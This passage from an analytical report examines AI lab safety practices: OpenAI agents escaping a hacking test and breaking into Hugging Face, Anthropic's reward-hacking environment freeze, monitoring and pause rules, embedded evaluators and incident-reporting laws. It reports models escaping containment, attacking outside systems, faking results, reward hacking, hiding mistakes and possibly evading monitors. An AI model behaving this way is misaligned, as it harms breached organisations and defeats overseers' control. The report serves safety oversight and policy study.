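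The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders knew by then that agents had taken over an internal service, and they had closed the known routes in about two days. Agents reached the internet by a different route in the first hour of 8 July. A longer pause would have given OpenAI time to extend its existing monitors to the tests, though it might not have revealed that route, which depended on a previously unknown flaw.

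### When it is worth stopping a test

A simple calculation helps to separate haste from other causes. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a test, *L* the damage if the warning is real and the test continues, and *p* the probability that this will happen. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

In an example with invented figures, stopping a test would cost $1 million in lost work, and a break-in would do $50 million of damage. The person on call should then stop the test if the probability of a break-in is above 2%. If a launch depends on the test, stopping it might cost $5 million, and the threshold rises to 10%.

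Someone who puts the probability that the model will escape at 5% would stop the test in an ordinary week but let it run before a launch, so the outcome depends on the schedule. Someone who believes the model can't escape, and puts the probability at 0.5%, would let the test run in both weeks. More time before the launch would change that second decision only if the person used it to investigate and revised the estimate.

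Haste therefore raises *C*. Underestimating a model makes the estimate of *p* too low, and weak containment raises the true *p*. Others also bear part of the damage. If OpenAI expected to bear only half of the $50 million, its thresholds would double to 4% and 20%, and it would take risks that Hugging Face would not have accepted.

The executives replied to the emails by arguing from the cost of delay, *C*. The decision of 27 June fits a low estimate of *p* better than a high estimate of *C*. The two causes can also combine, because someone in a hurry investigates less and may dismiss a danger that an extra day's work would have revealed.

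### Older warnings at OpenAI

Complaints that OpenAI puts products before safety are older than the current pace of releases. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as a leader of the Superalignment team, he wrote, as quoted in Lawfare, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman and Brockman replied that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

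Leike was a senior insider who gave up his job to say this, so he is a credible witness to OpenAI's priorities in 2024. But he complained about how the company divided its resources and didn't describe a particular launch that went ahead despite a warning.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please, flattering users and sometimes endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

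OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery specifically. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable measurements over its testers' unfavourable impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

In this case, the people in charge had received the warning and could have stopped the launch. They explained that they went ahead because they trusted their metrics, and OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline. A longer testing window would have helped only if someone had used it to build a test for what made the testers uneasy. Users' approval was also a poor guide, since people often enjoy flattery.

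As with the GPT-4o update, the on-call staff in June 2026 noticed something odd that the company had no scale for measuring. They had a tool that measured suspicious network traffic, but no agreed way to judge how serious it was that agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, but it could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face.

Internal warnings do sometimes stop a release. The Times reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. By then the company was under investigation and had paused some of its training, so it was far more receptive to the researchers than it had been to the two employees who sent emails months earlier.

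### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also attacked real systems during tests, and WIRED mentions a similar episode at Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Haste alone therefore does not explain such incidents, unless these developers were as hasty as OpenAI.

Several of these cases stem from the misconfigured tests that Irregular ran for four developers, so they are not four independent failures of judgement. They also differ from the Hugging Face attack because Irregular's systems had a live connection from the start, whereas OpenAI had meant to block the models' access and failed.

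A developer in a hurry may not check its contractor's work, so Irregular's error doesn't rule out release pressure as a cause. But the Times' reporting contains no sign that employees at Anthropic, Meta or Google had warned their executives and received an answer about the release date. The best comparison would be with a capable developer that faced no competition, but all three companies have competitors.

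METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents faked results, escaped from tests or did things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The total shows that the problem is widespread, though it counts faked results together with far more dangerous escapes.

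OpenAI's models have been involved in about a dozen known worrying incidents, more than any other developer's. In these incidents, the models hacked or tried to hack organisations, hid mistakes or moved files onto the open internet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI because the company had very bad security and sloppy training practices, but he added that its competitors were not much better. Kokotajlo is a persistent critic of OpenAI and was judging its current practices from outside the company.

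The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and test runs for misbehaviour. A developer that searched fewer records would probably report fewer incidents, even if its models behaved no better.

### Haste, misjudged capability or weak containment

The evidence is strongest for weak containment, because OpenAI describes it in detail. The company had relied on restrictions that models could get around through shared internal services, and it has since added several independent layers. In its defence, OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws. WIRED replies that long-established ways of isolating a network might have prevented the attack anyway. This criticism is fair, because such isolation is partly meant to limit the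 damage from undiscovered flaws.

The containment was weak partly because OpenAI misjudged what its models could do. The company writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI’s understanding of the threat at the time". Some tests needed access to outside software, and OpenAI allowed it because it did not expect its models to use that access to escape. WIRED found this perplexing because OpenAI had spent years warning the world about rapid progress in AI.

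The test was also badly matched to the models. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators thought some might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and let it work for a long time. Agents that got stuck looked for help elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

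Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expect better security controls alone to fail as agents become more capable. Events at OpenAI in September support this view. The company had paused training and strengthened its safeguards over the summer, but its latest model got through them to the internet. A review of older records then found other cases that nobody had noticed.

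There is much less direct evidence of haste, mainly one email exchange that the public hasn't seen. But the emails were about monitoring, and if the executives had responded by extending the company's monitors to its hacking tests, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Release pressure months earlier could therefore have contributed to the attack, even if nobody on call in June or July was thinking about a launch.

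David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October, wrote that the company works by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing with the models' abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company that expects to fix problems as they appear has less reason to act on a warning about a problem that hasn't yet done any harm.

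Trial and error worked tolerably well for GPT-4o, because users noticed the fault and OpenAI could reverse the update, but it works badly when the first clear sign of trouble is a break-in at another company. Robinson wants AI developers to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in several backups so that a single mistake does not cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought it nearly impossible to change OpenAI's thinking from within, because everything moved so fast.

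## Attempts to add time or staff

### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

In early April 2026, about three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic described the effort on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and its engineers were adding infrastructure quickly.

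Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer, after roughly two or three months.

Anthropic moved the engineers before it had a public failure to answer for. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) correctly placed the transfer in a push that preceded the response to the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly presented it as part of that response.

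The engineers and researchers did repair work that usually has no deadline. They cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and retired old shared services. Managers did not let teams return to their regular work until they had finished, which gave the repairs the priority that a launch normally has.

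But the push left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In May, while the push was under way, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that Irregular had misconfigured. For most tests, Anthropic was reviewing only a sample of the transcripts, and only afterwards. Another 150 engineers would have helped only if someone had asked them to check the contractors' test environments.

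Anthropic didn't publish what the transfer cost. Customers waited longer for new features, but not for new models. The company published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The safety team therefore had as many models to test as before.

Temporarily transferring staff can clear a backlog, but the backlog may return. Some of the repairs those staff make should still have a lasting effect. For example, a cluster that blocks outgoing traffic by default needs less monitoring than one that doesn't.

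### The freeze on training environments

Anthropic stopped another kind of work in April. Models learn partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they practise tasks in simulated environments and earn rewards for success. If an environment has a flaw, a model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

Anthropic had built software to check these environments, but by spring its staff were producing them faster than the company could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the software flagged, and new problems appeared faster than people could fix them. The company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are thinking.

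Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the environments' creators tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in production use for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

This is the clearest case of a large developer admitting that its checking fell behind its production. It supports the third link in the chain, that staff take on more work than they can finish, but it concerns training environments rather than vulnerability reports or pre-launch tests. Anthropic did not say whether a release date caused the rush.

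To find out what such flaws do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows how bad the results can be when every environment is faulty. Most environments in a normal training run are sound, so the experiment can't show how much harm the freeze prevented.

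The freeze also didn't fix everything. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which will give the reviewers more work.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work between July and October 2026. The table shows what continued in the meantime.

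| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | Each run until staff had secured it | Runs that staff had secured |
| Announced on 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and products |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Not stated | The same |
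| From 20 September | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Releases of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the model | Releases of smaller GPT-6.1 models |

OpenAI used the August pause to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first so that it would lose the least time. In a separate newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

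The most important change was to the rule for alarms. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are unsure are therefore supposed to pause it, whereas in June on-call staff had let a hacking test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

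OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches, though the figure varies widely. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. Experts estimate that the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack was $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

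The new monitoring soon detected a real incident. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September, a model in training got around a weak internet filter to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown staff were counting on did not happen and they were confused about what to do.

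Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI needed about a week to learn what its agents had done. Stopping the model now took longer than detecting the problem. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. More people on call might not have helped, since the reviewer started almost at once.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of its own models try to escape from the research systems. The company acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the models found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. They did not find an easy way to escape while hiding their activity from the monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Its most advanced models now train offline, as it describes in *Securing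 our frontier model training environment*.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

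The repairs also made work for other people. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers had to release new versions. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each organisation presumably had to investigate.

A pause in training doesn't necessarily give evaluators more time, because releases can continue. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and released three models during that time. Staff who had hoped to use the pause to catch up may have spent part of it on those launches.

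### Who can stop a release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the company shelved the model after internal tests showed it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI cited the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Models must now pass one safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

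The release dates don't yet show a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before that post, after its median interval between releases. Without the decision on GPT-6.1, the company would have released another major model in between. The extra requirements may therefore have kept releases from speeding up rather than slowed them down.

The decision also doesn't show that safety staff can stop a release themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. In the November post, OpenAI writes only that this group "may" review the decisions made at each stage. The leaders may have agreed with the researchers about GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case the decision doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

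Most of these stops followed a public failure. OpenAI tightened its rules in August because of the Hugging Face attack, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while several attorneys general were asking questions. A company in that position has much more to lose from a second accident and can more easily defend a delay to investors.

There are two partial exceptions. Anthropic's April push and freeze came before any of the summer's incidents were public, but they delayed features and training changes rather than a model. OpenAI gave a few employees access to a model built for long tasks, then paused that access after staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the pause on 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The pause applied to internal use rather than a planned launch.

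There is no public case of safety staff stopping a major release in a quiet period against executives' wishes. Such a case might never become public, because a company has little reason to announce that it almost released an unsafe model.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Still, the clause gives executives a formal way to lower their standards in response to a careless competitor, as the race model predicts.

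### Testing during training

Testing a model throughout its training spreads the work over months and reveals problems while they are still easy to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff returned to a version saved three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. If they had found these habits a week before launch, they would have had to choose between a long delay and a superficial fix.

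Late tests can also miss the effects of training. eSecurity Planet noted that the model Anthropic trained on the 80 faulty environments looked largely normal in broad safety tests, so anyone who tested only the finished model might have approved it.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. A full safety case, as used in aviation, is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this standard "aspirational" for AI.

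One objection is that staff have to do more tests in total, because a model that used to need one large assessment now needs one at each stage. Somebody also has to write the documents, and if the number of staff stays the same, reviewers may start to approve them as a formality.

A second objection is that a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor flags its misbehavior may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave well. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during training to reduce this risk.

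### Automated triage

Software already sorts most security alerts at OpenAI, and both companies now use models to monitor other models. This is the only practical way to check millions of runs, but someone still has to decide how to respond to each alarm.

Reviewing false alarms can still take a lot of staff time. A hypothetical monitor that checks 10,000 harmless runs a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them would produce 50 false alarms. If one person from each of the three teams that OpenAI pages spent 30 minutes on every alarm, the reviews would take 75 staff hours a day, more than nine people's full-time work. Reviewers with that much work may be tempted to dismiss alarms too quickly, as some at Anthropic did.

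Outsiders' reports are harder to process automatically than alerts from a company's own monitors, which come with complete records. An outsider's report may be vague, wrong or written to impress. Bugcrowd's human triagers wrongly closed PromptArmor's report after 17 days of questions, and a model could make the same mistake in seconds. The safest approach is probably to have software group duplicates and try to reproduce flaws, and to have a person approve every rejection.

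OpenAI is also bringing in outside researchers. On 2 November, it announced a security sprint in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. They will find more flaws, so OpenAI needs enough engineers to repair them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can follow a model from the start of its training. Amodei proposed them in September, and on 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access.

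Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

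Anthropic plans three levels of access:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, has this level.
2. Evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
3. Evaluators have access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. Only METR has this level.

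Anthropic has also made a deal with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. At that minimum, Anthropic would invest an average of $200 million a year, about 0.25% of its annual revenue at the October rate. There are still no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see, how they report or who should pay them.

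Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the group is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. More access may overload the evaluators too. John Strand, another security executive quoted in the article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

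Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which also raises concerns about independence. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic reportedly became more open during the talks. A company can also give one evaluator access and refuse another. ITPro reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

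Anthropic concluded that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, which had deep access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with a few days of access to a finished model could hardly have made the second finding.

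The public can't check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He also pointed out that the work had begun before the embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it.

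The review was also late, appearing on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. Anthropic had released three major models in between. Embedded evaluators could work faster because they are already inside the company, but their findings will influence a release only if they finish beforehand and the company listens.

### Shared flaw reports and legal protection

The proposals by Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, are meant to help outsiders who find a flaw. They recommend three changes:

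- Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws in AI systems and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would accept a broad range of flaws, including behavioural ones, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to every developer and organisation it affects.

A shared system would be especially useful for jailbreaks, since a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others. A researcher would no longer have to find the right address at five companies, so fewer reports would get lost. The system would also keep the dates of all the reports in one place, so anyone with access could compare how long each company takes to handle them.

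The obvious drawback is that these changes could also increase the number of reports. In the earlier queue example, a team that can handle 20 reports a week and receives 18 takes an average of 2.5 working days to finish each one after it arrives. A standard form might cut the work per report by a fifth, which would raise the team's capacity to 25. But if the broader rules and legal protection also brought in a third more reports, the team would receive 24 a week and the average would double to five days. More flaws would come to light, but researchers would wait longer.

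AI can also fill in a form convincingly, so a standard format won't keep out worthless reports. A shared system would attract attackers. The recent leaks from private groups of open-source maintainers also show how hard it is to keep a flaw secret when many people know about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, but Hacktron's researchers entered employees' accounts through a forum that OpenAI had excluded from testing. Extending legal protection to such cases would cover useful work but also some reckless intrusions. Developers would have to accept that risk or specify how far a researcher may go to prove a flaw.

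### What the rules require

Laws and codes could force companies to add time even when their competitors don't. The rules below mostly concern notices to authorities.

| Rule | Whom it binds | From when | Main duty | Does it require an answer to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | The underlying duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Give evaluators enough time; report serious incidents to authorities | No |
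| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | No deadline for a reply |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
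| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No |

Only the EU code deals directly with testing time. It gives 20 working days as a guide to what is adequate, not a fixed minimum. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta refused. The UK institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but that was in early 2026, before the Commission could enforce the underlying duties.

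The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating vulnerability reports. Its deadlines apply only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. The company then has to send a first warning, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. If an honest researcher finds the flaw first, as in all the cases that researchers have published about OpenAI, the company has no duty to notify anyone.

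From December 2027, the act will also require companies to have a policy for coordinated disclosure, publish a contact address and repair flaws without delay. These duties should help researchers, although a company could still leave a report unanswered for weeks without missing a specific deadline. The act covers apps that users install, such as ChatGPT's Mac app, and the online services those apps need, but generally not services that exist only as websites.

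The California law limits critical safety incidents to those involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic risk or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A leak of private chats wouldn't normally count. Members of the public can report an incident to the state, but the developer doesn't have to answer them.

SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on serious risks report a danger anonymously, and to give the person who reports it monthly updates on the investigation. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring might have used such a channel, and the updates would have told them what the company was doing. But the law doesn't require executives to delay a launch.

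OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the California law and the EU code, including how staff detect and triage serious incidents and report them to authorities. Preparing these reports takes time from people who understand the incident, who are often the people who would fix it.

Legal deadlines can delay work that has no deadline. A security team that must notify an authority within 24 hours will do that first, then the tasks for the next launch, and then the reports from outside researchers. A rule requiring a person to answer those reports within, say, ten working days would give them some priority, but companies might respond with quick, careless rejections unless researchers could appeal.

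Illinois's SB 315 instead requires audits. An audit doesn't give researchers answers to their reports either, but an auditor could ask for records that no developer publishes, such as how many reports arrive each week, how long each waits for a decision, and whether waits get longer around launches.
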